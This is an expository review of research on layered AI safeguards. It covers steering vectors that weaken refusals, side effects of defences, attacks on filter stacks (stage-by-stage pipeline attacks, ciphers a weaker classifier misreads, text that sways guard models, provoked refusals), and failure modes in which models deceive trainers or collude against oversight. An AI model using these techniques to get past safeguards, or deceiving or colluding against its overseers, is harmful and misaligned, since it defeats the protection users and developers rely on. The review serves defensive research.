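Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the geometric explanation directly in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They then measured attack success on 100 harmful requests, posed both plainly and using two simple fixed templates. Depending on the vector and the attack, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a template, most changes were under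 15 points, but steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the rate from 4% to 42%.

A trait's meaning was a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made the models harder to attack, though it doesn't sound like a safety measure. The *cosine similarity* between the steering vector and the refusal direction was a better guide. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Li and colleagues found the refusal direction by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests. With one of the templates, the similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. The reported statistics imply that each of these results rests on only about nine vectors.

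Overlap with the refusal direction may not be the main cause of the side effect. In the example above, removing the overlap eliminates the side effect, because deleting the first coordinate of v = (−0.5, 2) leaves (0, 2), which doesn't affect refusals. But when Li and colleagues made the same correction to real steering vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later parts of the network recreate the component they removed. The measured overlap may still be a good warning sign of the side effect.

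### Steering for safety

The same geometry limits what a developer can gain by steering towards refusal. Li and colleagues' vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights happened to point towards refusal. It lowered attack success but sharply increased false refusals in the Qwen models. Long and colleagues would call this a safety shift.

A steering vector built from both harmless and harmful requests may avoid some of this. Xiong and colleagues paired 50 harmless instructions with helpful openings and 50 harmful ones with refusals, derived a single vector from the mixture, and compared it with ordinary compliance steering on Llama-3.

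| Steering | Harmless requests refused | Attack success, undisguised | Attack success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| Compliance | 0% | 36% | 93% |
| Mixed | 1% | 5% | 76% |

The 4% and 36% differ slightly from the 2% and 38.5% that they report elsewhere for the same comparison, so gaps of a few points mean little. The mixed vector avoided nearly all the harm of compliance steering, but it didn't make the model safer than it was without steering. It also raised the share of harmless requests answered by only one percentage point, because Llama-3 refused so few of them without steering.

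Neither study put filters around the steered model. An output filter might still catch the harmful answers that steering lets through, so the complete system might not be weaker even though the model is.

### Teaching a model to notice steering

Someone who can run a model on their own computer can steer it to do harm by adding a vector to its activations, so a developer might want the model to notice this tampering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to report whether a vector had been added and which concept it represented. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training and gave no false alarms.

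The training had a bad side effect on refusals. Fonseca Rivera and Africa gave Qwen 2.5 32B 100 undisguised harmful requests before and after training, then repeated the test while steering the model towards compliance with increasing strength.

| Steering strength | Complied before training | Complied after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
| 16 | 13% | 49% |
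| 32 | 19% | 55% |

Even without steering, the trained model complied with 22 more requests than the original, a difference far too large to be chance. The trained model was also more sensitive to steering, even though it could detect it. At the highest strength, steering added 32 percentage points to the trained model's compliance rate and 18 to the original's. The scoring matched phrases in the answers, so these figures don't measure how useful the harmful answers would have been.

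Detecting the vector didn't help the models resist it on ordinary facts either. In five models, steering towards a chosen wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training. Part of this increase occurred because strong steering often made the original models produce nonsense, which counted as a failure, whereas the trained models stayed fluent and gave the chosen wrong answer.

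The fine-tuning itself probably caused the loss of refusals, and the task of detecting steering had little to do with it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa favor this explanation, citing research in which even light fine-tuning eroded earlier safety training. Half of their training examples were ordinary instructions, included to preserve the model's general abilities, but these weren't enough to preserve its refusals. To confirm the explanation, they would need to train the same model for equally long on something unrelated and measure its refusals again, which they don't report doing.

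### Side effects on other risks

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) did run that kind of control in *One Risk Down, Another Up*. Their method, CrossRiskEval, checks whether a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to others. It uses nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy, including the share of harmful instructions that a model doesn't refuse, its agreement with stereotypes, and how often it reveals real email addresses from its training data.

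They tested 32 defended models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, each with one added defence. They made 18 of these themselves, by applying six defences to three base models, and the other 14 came from the defences' original developers. For each risk that the defence wasn't meant to address, they ran the base model and the defended model five times with matched random seeds and calculated

relative change = (risk after − risk before) / risk before

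The analysis left out cases where a very low starting risk would make a small change look enormous. Of the 166 remaining comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change. In those 128, the defence made the other risk worse in 83 and better in 45.

The 77.1% means that side effects are common, but it doesn't measure how large they are. In one case that Meng and colleagues examined further, a model's error rate at recognising stereotypes rose only from 59.0% to 59.9%. With a 5% threshold and no correction for the number of tests, about eight of the 166 comparisons would look significant by chance alone. The five runs also differed only in the random choice of words, so they show that a particular defended model differs from its base model, but not whether training another model with the same defence would produce the same side effect.

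Whether other risks rose or fell depended on both the defence and the base model. In the 18 models that Meng and colleagues made, fairness defences raised other risks in 22 comparisons and lowered them in 8, while safety defences raised them in 9 and lowered them in 17. The privacy method NPO made Llama-3.2-1B refuse fewer harmful instructions but made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more.

Testing only direct requests could miss the harm a safety defence does to privacy. After a defence made a Mistral model unlearn harmful behaviour, the model responded to direct requests for private information as before, but an extraction attack recovered email addresses at a 60% higher rate.

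For four cases where a risk had risen, Meng and colleagues gave the base model a matching amount of training on school mathematics instead of the defence.

| Defence | Model | Risk | Change after defence | Change after maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (NPO) | Llama-3.2-1B | Harmful instructions not refused | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Fairness (Task Vector) | Gemma-2-2B | Harmful instructions not refused | +56.3% | +19.9% |
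| Fairness (Unbias) | Llama-3.2-1B | Poor judgement about privacy | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Fairness (Unbias) | Llama-3.1-8B | Poor judgement about privacy | +19.6% | −12.5% |

Fine-tuning in general therefore explains at most some of these side effects. Meng and colleagues chose cases where the defence had already done harm, so the table probably overstates the typical gap between defences and ordinary training.

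CrossRiskEval leaves out filters and never adds a second defence to a model that already has one of the six, so most of its results don't test how stacked safety measures affect each other. The results on harmful instructions are an exception, because the base models already had refusal training. Adding a defence for privacy or fairness weakened that training, which counts as interference under the definitions used here. With NPO, for example, the share of harmful instructions that Llama-3.2-1B didn't refuse rose from 37% to 50%.

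Meng and colleagues traced part of this effect to individual neurons in the network. In the NPO case, they found 83 neurons that affected both privacy and refusals, where raising a neuron's activation improved one and worsened the other. They then repeated the privacy training while holding the weights attached to those neurons fixed. The new model met the same privacy target and failed to refuse only 42% of harmful instructions, which undid about three-fifths of the damage. The same technique reduced the side effect in all five cases they tried, by 35% to 196% (above 100% means the risk ended up lower than before the defence).

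### Can developers predict which defences will conflict?

Researchers studied similar conflicts in other kinds of machine learning before language models. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) surveys defences that mostly protect classifiers. Duddu, Sebastian Szyller and Asokan had earlier conjectured that *overfitting* and *memorisation* underlie many of the defences' side effects. A model overfits when it does better on its training examples than on new ones, and memorises when it retains details of individual examples. A defence that changes how much a model memorises will affect every risk, and every other defence, that depends on memorisation.

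Differential privacy can strengthen one safeguard and weaken another. It adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model, which makes it harder for an attacker to find out whose data the developer used. The noise also weakens the effect of any harmful examples planted in the training data. But some developers plant unusual examples as a *watermark*, so that they can recognise a stolen copy of the model by its answers to them. Differential privacy makes the model less likely to remember the watermark too. It can also make the model less fair to some demographic groups.

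This account fits defences that depend on what a model retains about particular examples. It seems less useful for explaining why JSON steering weakens refusals, since steering involves no training. Shared directions in the activations are a more natural explanation for that case.

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan also propose Def\Con, a quick procedure for predicting whether two defences will conflict when a developer applies one after the other.

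1. If both act at the same stage (before, during or after training), they conflict when B changes the whole model or the whole training set, because B may undo A's changes. If B affects only particular examples or answers, they don't conflict.
2. If they act at different stages, the developer asks whether A deliberately makes use of something that is normally a risk. If it doesn't, the procedure predicts no conflict.
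3. If A does use such a risk, the two conflict when B reduces that risk.

A watermark planted before training relies on the model's vulnerability to planted examples. Training the model to resist manipulated inputs tends to reduce that vulnerability. Def\Con therefore predicts a conflict, and experiments have found one. When there are more than two defences, Def\Con checks them in pairs.

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a simpler rule, that two defences conflict only if they act at the same stage. They scored both by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on pairs that conflict and the accuracy on pairs that don't. Random guessing would score about 50%. On eight combinations from earlier research, Def\Con scored 90% and the simpler rule 40%. On 30 previously untested combinations, they scored 86% and 36%. The second comparison is more informative because Duddu and colleagues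 had used earlier research to refine Def\Con. All 30 tests used small image classifiers trained on pictures of clothes or faces.

The procedure would do less well on the language models above. It would correctly predict that training a model to detect steering could damage its refusals, since refusal training and detection training both change the whole model during training. But it would also predict damage from every later round of fine-tuning, whereas some of the privacy training in Meng and colleagues' experiments made models refuse harmful instructions more often. Step 2 would also miss the conflict between refusal training and steering, because they act at different stages and refusal training doesn't make use of a risk. Def\Con may be a useful first check, but it doesn't estimate how large a conflict will be, and a prediction of "no conflict" isn't a good reason to skip testing.

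### Do the same guardrails help every model?

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) kept each model fixed and changed the layers around it, whereas developers in the earlier cases changed the model itself. It simulates the control room of a nuclear power plant, run by five AI agents with different jobs. An attacker sends the agents up to ten messages, posing as a manager or a supplier, for example, and can adapt each message to how they respond. The attack succeeds if the plant loses a critical safety function, such as cooling of the reactor core. The simulator, rather than an AI judge, determines whether this happens.

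The optional guardrails include checks on who sent a message, a two-person rule for important actions, a requirement to cite the relevant procedure, and a lock on certain alarms. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 with all of these guardrails and with none, in normal operation and during a small coolant leak. They also varied whether the system included a safety adviser, a fifth agent running on the same model as the others. Each figure in the first four rows below comes from about 72 attack sessions.

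| Scenario | Safety adviser | GPT-5.4-mini: attack success without and with guardrails | Claude Haiku 4.5: attack success without and with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Yes | 18.1%, 1.4% | 33.3%, 43.1% |
| Normal operation | No | 26.4%, 20.8% | 38.2%, 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Yes | 40.3%, 29.2% | 33.3%, 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | No | 23.6%, 29.2% | 40.8%, 44.4% |
| All sessions | | 27.1%, 20.2% | 36.4%, 38.5% |

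With the adviser present, the guardrails cut attack success on GPT-5.4-mini by 16.7 percentage points in normal operation and by 11.1 during the leak. The same guardrails raised attack success on Claude Haiku 4.5 by 9.8 points in normal operation. Lee and colleagues conclude that a set of guardrails can protect one model and weaken another.

The evidence for the first half of that claim is much stronger than for the second. In normal operation with the adviser, successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini fell from 13 to 1, a drop that chance would produce about once in a thousand tests. Successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24 to 31. If the guardrails made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 23% of the time, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 26. This was also the largest rise in four comparisons. The other three showed a fall of 4.9 points,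 no change and a rise of 3.6 points. Over all sessions, the guardrails' effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 is indistinguishable from zero.

Even these calculations are generous, because they treat every session as independent. Lee and colleagues ran each attack strategy twice, so the two sessions in each pair are probably similar. They also generated new attacks for each model, so some of the differences may reflect a lucky or unlucky set of attacks. They say the largest effects need to be confirmed with repeated runs.

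The results for the safety adviser are just as mixed. Lee and colleagues found that, in normal operation with guardrails on, adding the adviser cut attack success on GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised it on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.3% to 43.1%. In their logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from impostors that the GPT adviser vetoed. But in the other three conditions, attack success on Claude Haiku 4.5 was lower with the adviser than without it. The largest increase was on GPT-5.4-mini during the leak with guardrails off, where attack success rose from 23.6% without the adviser to 40.3% with it.

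Lee and colleagues suspect that the guardrails might do less for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it more often wrote its harmful messages as ordinary prose. Many of the guardrails check structured actions, such as a formal request to adjust a valve, and didn't check prose. This could explain why the guardrails didn't help, but not why they would make things worse, since a guardrail that never acts can't cause an attack to succeed. If the rise is real, some guardrail must have done harm, perhaps by blocking or delaying an action that would have kept the plant safe. Lee and colleagues don't report testing for this.

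Replaying identical attacks with the guardrails on and off would be a fairer test. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded sessions, but to compare models, adding two open ones, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Each of the four models failed in 8.7% to 12.1% of the sessions. At least one model failed in 50 sessions, and all four failed in none, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that different models have different weaknesses. If the models failed independently, the results would be similar, with at least one failing in about 55 sessions and all four almost certainly failing in none. But each model faced each session only once, and a model that failed might have coped on a second try. Without repeated runs of the same model, like Alotaibi and Ahmed's control, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference between models is luck.

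## Does a stack give attackers anything new to exploit?

Stacking creates a weakness only if an attacker can do something to the full system that would be harder or impossible with one of its layers removed. An attack that gets past every layer shows that the stack isn't strong enough, but not that stacking made the system weaker, since the same attack might have beaten a single layer more easily.

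### Can several weak defences make a strong one?

Researchers first tested this on image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier misidentify it. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three combinations of weak defences, using adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the system. They measured the *distortion*, the size of the smallest change they could find that fooled the system.

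On small colour photographs, fooling an undefended classifier required a distortion of 0.11. Adding three detectors, any of which could reject an image, raised that to 0.18, which people still couldn't see. Depending on the pair of detectors, 18% to 96% of the images made to fool one also fooled the other, which He and colleagues think is why the combination helped so little. The two highest rates come from the same detector, which almost any of these images fooled.

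One pair of defences did worse than the stronger of the two alone. Attackers needed a distortion of 0.945 to defeat a defence that reduced the number of colours in a photograph before classifying it, but only 0.601 to defeat a detector that combined this step with smoothing. This is weak evidence that smoothing did harm. The attack on the colour defence depended partly on luck, so 0.945 may overstate that defence's strength. The combined detector also compared several versions of the image instead of classifying just one, so smoothing was not the only difference.

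Later work mostly supports the 2017 result. *ATHENA* (2020) argued that many diverse weak defences can complement each other, but adaptive tests in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) found that ensembles built from transformed images were less robust than expected. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, cut a newer ensemble's accuracy on attacked images from 62% to 11% on one collection and from 48% to 14% on another. (They had to correct an earlier version, in which a bug had let the attack make changes ten times larger than the rules allowed.)

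The attacker in He and colleagues' study knew every weight in the system, whereas someone attacking a commercial language model usually sees only its responses. But stacks around language models have also failed against attacks designed for them. In *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, a pipeline stopped every standard attack on a set of clearly harmful requests, but an attack designed for pipelines succeeded on 71% of those requests. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reported that one attack got 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifiers while reducing the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

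Neither result shows that the layers made the system worse. In the FAR.AI study, the 71% attack success rate was still lower than that of a standard attack on the same model without filters.

### Responses that reveal which layer refused

Suppose a stack has three layers, and one attempt in 100 gets past each. If the layers are independent, one attempt in a million gets past all three. But if the response shows which layer refused, an attacker may be able to work on each layer separately, at about 100 attempts each, and combine the solutions. Beating the stack then takes about 300 attempts instead of a million. This removes most of the benefit of stacking, though the stack still takes three times as many attempts to beat as a single layer.

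Real systems have had this leak. *STACK* reports that Claude Opus 4's responses disclosed which component had blocked a query, and that an attacker could infer this for GPT-5 from indirect signs. Commercial services still provide some of this information. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's refusal carries a special code and a policy category, while the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes an error message that names the category of content that triggered the filter.

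McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the protected model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request. This would remove information that honest customers use. Anthropic tells developers to watch for the refusal code so that their software can clear the conversation or retry the request on another model. OpenAI asks users who contest a block to send the exact safety message they received, which would help little if all messages were identical. A company could handle the retry itself, as Anthropic already offers to do, but a noticeably weaker answer might then reveal that a classifier had intervened.

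Timing can reveal the same thing. OpenAI warns in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a check may make a response take longer than usual. McKenzie and colleagues suggest running every stage even after an earlier one has flagged the request. This adds little computation in a stack where every harmless request already goes through all the layers, because the extra work applies only to the few requests that the stack refuses.

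Hiding the timing adds much more overhead in a cascade. Anthropic's probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, so running that classifier on every exchange would mean running it about 18 times as often. The developer could instead delay every response to match the slowest, but then all users would have to wait.

It's hard to say how much these measures would achieve. When McKenzie and colleagues developed their attack on a substitute pipeline and transferred it to the real target, it succeeded on 33% of requests instead of 71%. They spent about a thirtieth as much computing time on this version, which may have made it weaker. But they chose the best candidates by checking them against the target's individual filters, which an attacker facing uniform refusals couldn't do.

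### Filters that attackers can study separately

If a filter is also available outside the stack, an attacker can practise on it without contacting the protected system. The 33% result demonstrates a version of this risk, since the researchers built their substitute from a different public model. Their summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), therefore recommends keeping filter models strictly separate from public ones. The paper also suggests training guard models on private data, so that they differ from anything an attacker can download.

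Outsiders can learn about a filter even when it is kept private. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) shows that they can identify which of four open guard models a system uses, though identifying a proprietary one is harder. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), Yao, Xia and colleagues closely approximated commercial guardrails for less than $85 each.

Secrecy also hurts defenders. Small developers rely on public guard models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, and many couldn't afford to train their own. Outside researchers also need access to individual layers. SecureBio needed it to notice the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer can give vetted testers that access privately, but then the developer decides who gets it.

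### Guard models that text can influence

A guard model has to read the attacker's text, so the text can influence its classification. In Zhu, Wang and colleagues' tests, one set of instructions aimed at the classifier got 84% of harmful prompts past it on two of three models.

Under a veto rule, a guard model fooled in this way adds no protection. The danger is greater if the guard's approval replaces another check, as when a developer stops asking the user to confirm risky commands because a guard model now reviews them. An attacker who can influence the guard then faces less protection than before the guard was added.

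An agent's own refusal can also give attackers an opening. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Johann Rehberger's attack on Auto Mode worked because the model refused to take one risky step. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed.

Designers can avoid the risk of an attacker persuading a guard model by using a fixed rule instead, wherever one is enough. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends limits on tools, lists of permitted network destinations, caps on transactions and human approval for irreversible actions. Deep and colleagues go further and argue that the model under attack "cannot also be the component enforcing the defense". A fixed rule can protect a stored password, but developers still need a classifier that interprets text to catch dangerous answers about chemistry,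 and they have to accept that some text may fool it.

### Text that the filter and the model read differently

A filter is often smaller than the model it protects, so the model may understand text that the filter can't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the user and the model communicate in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor doesn't understand.

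Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Some complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of harmful prompts past Anthropic's classifier, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy when using them.

The mismatch can be total, as when *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two guard models that accept only text. The guards never received the images that the protected model saw, and they let everything through. More training for the guards would not have helped, because the failure came from how the researchers had connected the parts.

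FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends filters that can read common encodings, structured data and text inside images, and that consider earlier messages. It also recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and activations, which helps when the visible text is encoded.

Better filters cost more to run, and one that understood everything the model understands might cost nearly as much as the model. A developer could save money by blocking any text the filter can't read, but this would shut out people who write in languages the filter handles badly. As with a guard model that text can influence, the mismatch between what the filter and the model understand makes the system worse only if someone relaxed another layer because they believed the filter covered it.

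### Refusals that attackers provoke

An attacker who can get a filter to block someone else's legitimate request can also deny that person service, without obtaining a harmful answer. Stacking does create this weakness, because the attack only works if there is a filter to trigger.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated such attacks on local test systems. A production system had a similar problem, as Frichette describes in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*. Anthropic had published test text that always made Claude refuse, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. An attacker who got that text into a document, log or shared chat that Claude read could stop it from responding. If the application kept the text in its conversation history, every later request failed too. Frichette points to malware that used the technique. Anthropic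 had fixed the problem by May 2026.

Applications can limit the damage from provoked refusals. Frichette recommends removing the text that triggered the refusal before retrying, keeping as little history as possible, watching for sudden increases in refusals and having a fallback, such as a person or a simple rule. The fallback needs its own safeguards, or an attacker could provoke refusals to reach a less protected system. Developers can also reduce the risk by lowering the filter's false refusal rate, though the filter may then miss more attacks.

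Account-level enforcement can harm people other than the user responsible. OpenAI may temporarily suspend a customer's whole organisation for suspicious cybersecurity activity, unless the customer has given each end user a separate identifier, which lets OpenAI suspend only that user. But customers then have to track their users, and mistaken blocks may be hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company can't currently unblock an individual identifier that was blocked over biology or chemistry.

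### Filters that leak private information

Some privacy filters leak the information they are meant to protect. Many developers use an output filter to stop a model from repeating its training data word for word. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that such a filter can reveal what the training data contains, because it blocks text that appears there. They used this to find the cut-off date of the training data for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They also showed that such a filter could expose private keys in a model's training data even if the model hadn't memorised them.

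Debenedetti and colleagues found that adding a second privacy measure, *deduplication*, to differential privacy can also protect people less than differential privacy alone, which is a case of interference. Deduplication removes repeated or very similar records before training, so one person's record can cause several others to be removed. That record then affects the model more than the guarantee of differential privacy allows. To avoid this, a designer has to calculate the guarantee for the whole system, including its filters, which the researchers found difficult.

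They identified a similar risk in filters that compare queries from different users, because one user may be able to learn what another has asked. This risk could also apply to the monitoring across many interactions that UK AISI recommends. A monitor that flags accounts for later review should leak less information than one that blocks queries immediately, because it gives an attacker less feedback.

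### Do extra layers still raise the attacker's cost?

A stack that attackers can beat may still be worth having if beating it takes long enough. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, after several companies had added layers. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for the earlier system, and more than seven hours to develop a new one for the later system. The systems may have differed in other ways too, so the extra layers might not account for all of the added time.

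Comparing different kinds of request to the same model is more informative. UK AISI found that one model took much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests, and notes that developers sometimes build extra monitors for a single category. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gives the times as five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other requests. A gap in this direction is what one would expect if the added monitors worked, though refusal training may also be stronger for biology. For hacking, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

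Attack costs vary just as much between companies. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 combinations of known static attacks on four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of requests in one dangerous field. Finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they attribute this to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. But they didn't test that explanation by removing the layers from any model. An attacker who gives up on one model can also switch to another.

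Money alone is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost only about $330 in fees, but it took months to develop and 660,000 queries to run. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. For the attack on OpenAI's classifier, UK AISI used accounts exempt from bans, and it says OpenAI would probably have closed ordinary accounts after repeated flags.

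That exemption matters a lot because each blocking layer that raises a flag gives the developer a chance to catch the attacker, even if a later attempt would have got through. If the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and only one flag in 1,000 led to a ban, the attacker would lose about 330 accounts.

Developers can also learn from the attempts they see. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used ten months of real conversations to test a jailbreak detector that retrained itself every week on its own labels. Retraining cut the share of jailbreaks the detector missed from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless requests wrongly flagged.

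A ban works only if the company can recognise the banned person when they return. OpenAI warns its customers that blocking an identifier achieves little if the blocked user can open a new account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines attackers who split a harmful task into ordinary-looking requests and spread them across accounts with no visible connection. Timing and routing give imperfect clues about which accounts belong together, and linking accounts more aggressively would also block more innocent users.

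## Could one underlying cause defeat every layer at once?

If several layers of a stack depend on the same condition, they could all fail when it changes, even without an attack. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai look for such conditions across seven *alignment techniques*, which are ways of training or designing AI systems to avoid causing harm.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

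- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the raters with an AI model that follows written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training* uses a weaker supervisor's labels to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
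- *Debate* trains AI systems to argue opposing sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- *Representation engineering* finds and changes the activations that represent concepts such as honesty. Circuit breakers are one example.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.
- In *iterated amplification*, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve, and developers train a more capable system on the combined results.

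Dung and Mai define a *failure mode* as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They consider seven general ones:

- *Cost*: developers can't or won't accept the expense or lost performance that safety requires.
- *Capability*: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- *Deception*: models start pretending to share their developers' aims early in training.
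- *Collusion*: AI systems cooperate to get round oversight.
- *Emergent misalignment*: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- *Evaluation*: judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- *Generalisation*: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable to the failure mode, and a question mark means Dung and Mai were unsure.

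| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
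| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes. All three use feedback to adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities in pretraining. A deceptive model could give the answers that earn good feedback and behave differently later. If nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, the feedback is unreliable whether it comes from a person or a model.

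Dung and Mai therefore favour research on combining debate with representation engineering. They think debate could expose a deceptive model, because mathematical results show that honest debaters can win under idealised assumptions, even against much stronger opponents. Representation engineering avoids four of debate's weaknesses and shares only one, generalisation.

Pairing debate with representation engineering would cover most of the failure modes but provide little redundancy. Representation engineering may fail if a model is deceptive, leaving only debate, and if the debaters collude, only representation engineering is left. Dung and Mai also knew of no highly capable general-purpose model trained with debate, so it isn't clear that the two techniques are compatible.

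Dung and Mai's table and text are inconsistent in places. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text describes it as prone to both. If the text is right, the technique would have four failure modes instead of two, which would weaken their case that it is among the most promising on paper. They list generalisation as a weakness of representation engineering in the table and the detailed analysis, but not in the later discussion. In the table they are unsure whether Scientist AI is vulnerable to capability growth, but in the text they call it vulnerable.

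Each "yes" is a judgement that a condition could make a technique fail, so the table doesn't measure how often techniques fail together. Two techniques with the same "yes" might fail at different times. RLHF could fail once a model's work is too advanced for people to judge, however gradually that happens. Weak-to-strong training could fail if a new model is so much more capable than the last that the older one can't supervise it. Slow progress past human ability might therefore defeat RLHF but leave weak-to-strong training working. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and leave out monitors and other measures that limit harm from an imperfectly aligned model.

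### Safety that depends on the first few words

The best-documented shared cause in deployed models is that refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that versions of the same model with and without safety training gave to each token of harmful answers. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the two versions differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that.

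A model without safety training rarely gives harmful answers if its answers start with a refusal, because text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with an apology and a refusal.

Training tends to produce this shortcut because little in the process penalises it. People who write example answers don't start a harmful one and then refuse partway through. A model that always refuses in its first few words never produces the later text that a reward could penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that standard training barely changes a model's probabilities at later positions, because the base model's tendency to continue whatever has begun weakens the training signal there.

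Qi and colleagues then retrained the chat version of Llama-2 on 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, mixed with ordinary instructions. The table gives attack success rates on the same kinds of harmful request before and after this retraining.

| What the attack changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
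| String found by automated search added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Settings for choosing tokens at random | 54.9% | 11.3% |

One training change helped against all of these attacks, which is good evidence that they exploit a common weakness. The automated search still succeeded half as often as before, so it probably exploits another weakness too. The retrained model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

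A safety prompt, refusal training and steering towards refusal can all work by making a refusal more likely in the first few words of a response, so together they may do little once a harmful answer is under way. Nobody seems to have measured this for a complete stack, but Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a suggestive result in *First Token Matters*, a study of small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models' internal signal associated with refusal stayed fairly strong while they read a harmful prompt, then dropped sharply at the first generated token.

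Yang and colleagues trained a single artificial token to keep the signal high and put it at that position. They also combined it with SafePath, which trains a model to open its reasoning with a safety phrase. On one model with 8 billion parameters, adding the token to SafePath raised the success rate of a set of jailbreak prompts from 0.8% to 11.3%, which counts as interference. On two other models, adding the token lowered the rate from 17.6% to 13.2% and from 14.7% to 9.1%. The two measures may conflict on the first model because both are meant to control the opening, though Yang and colleagues don't test this.

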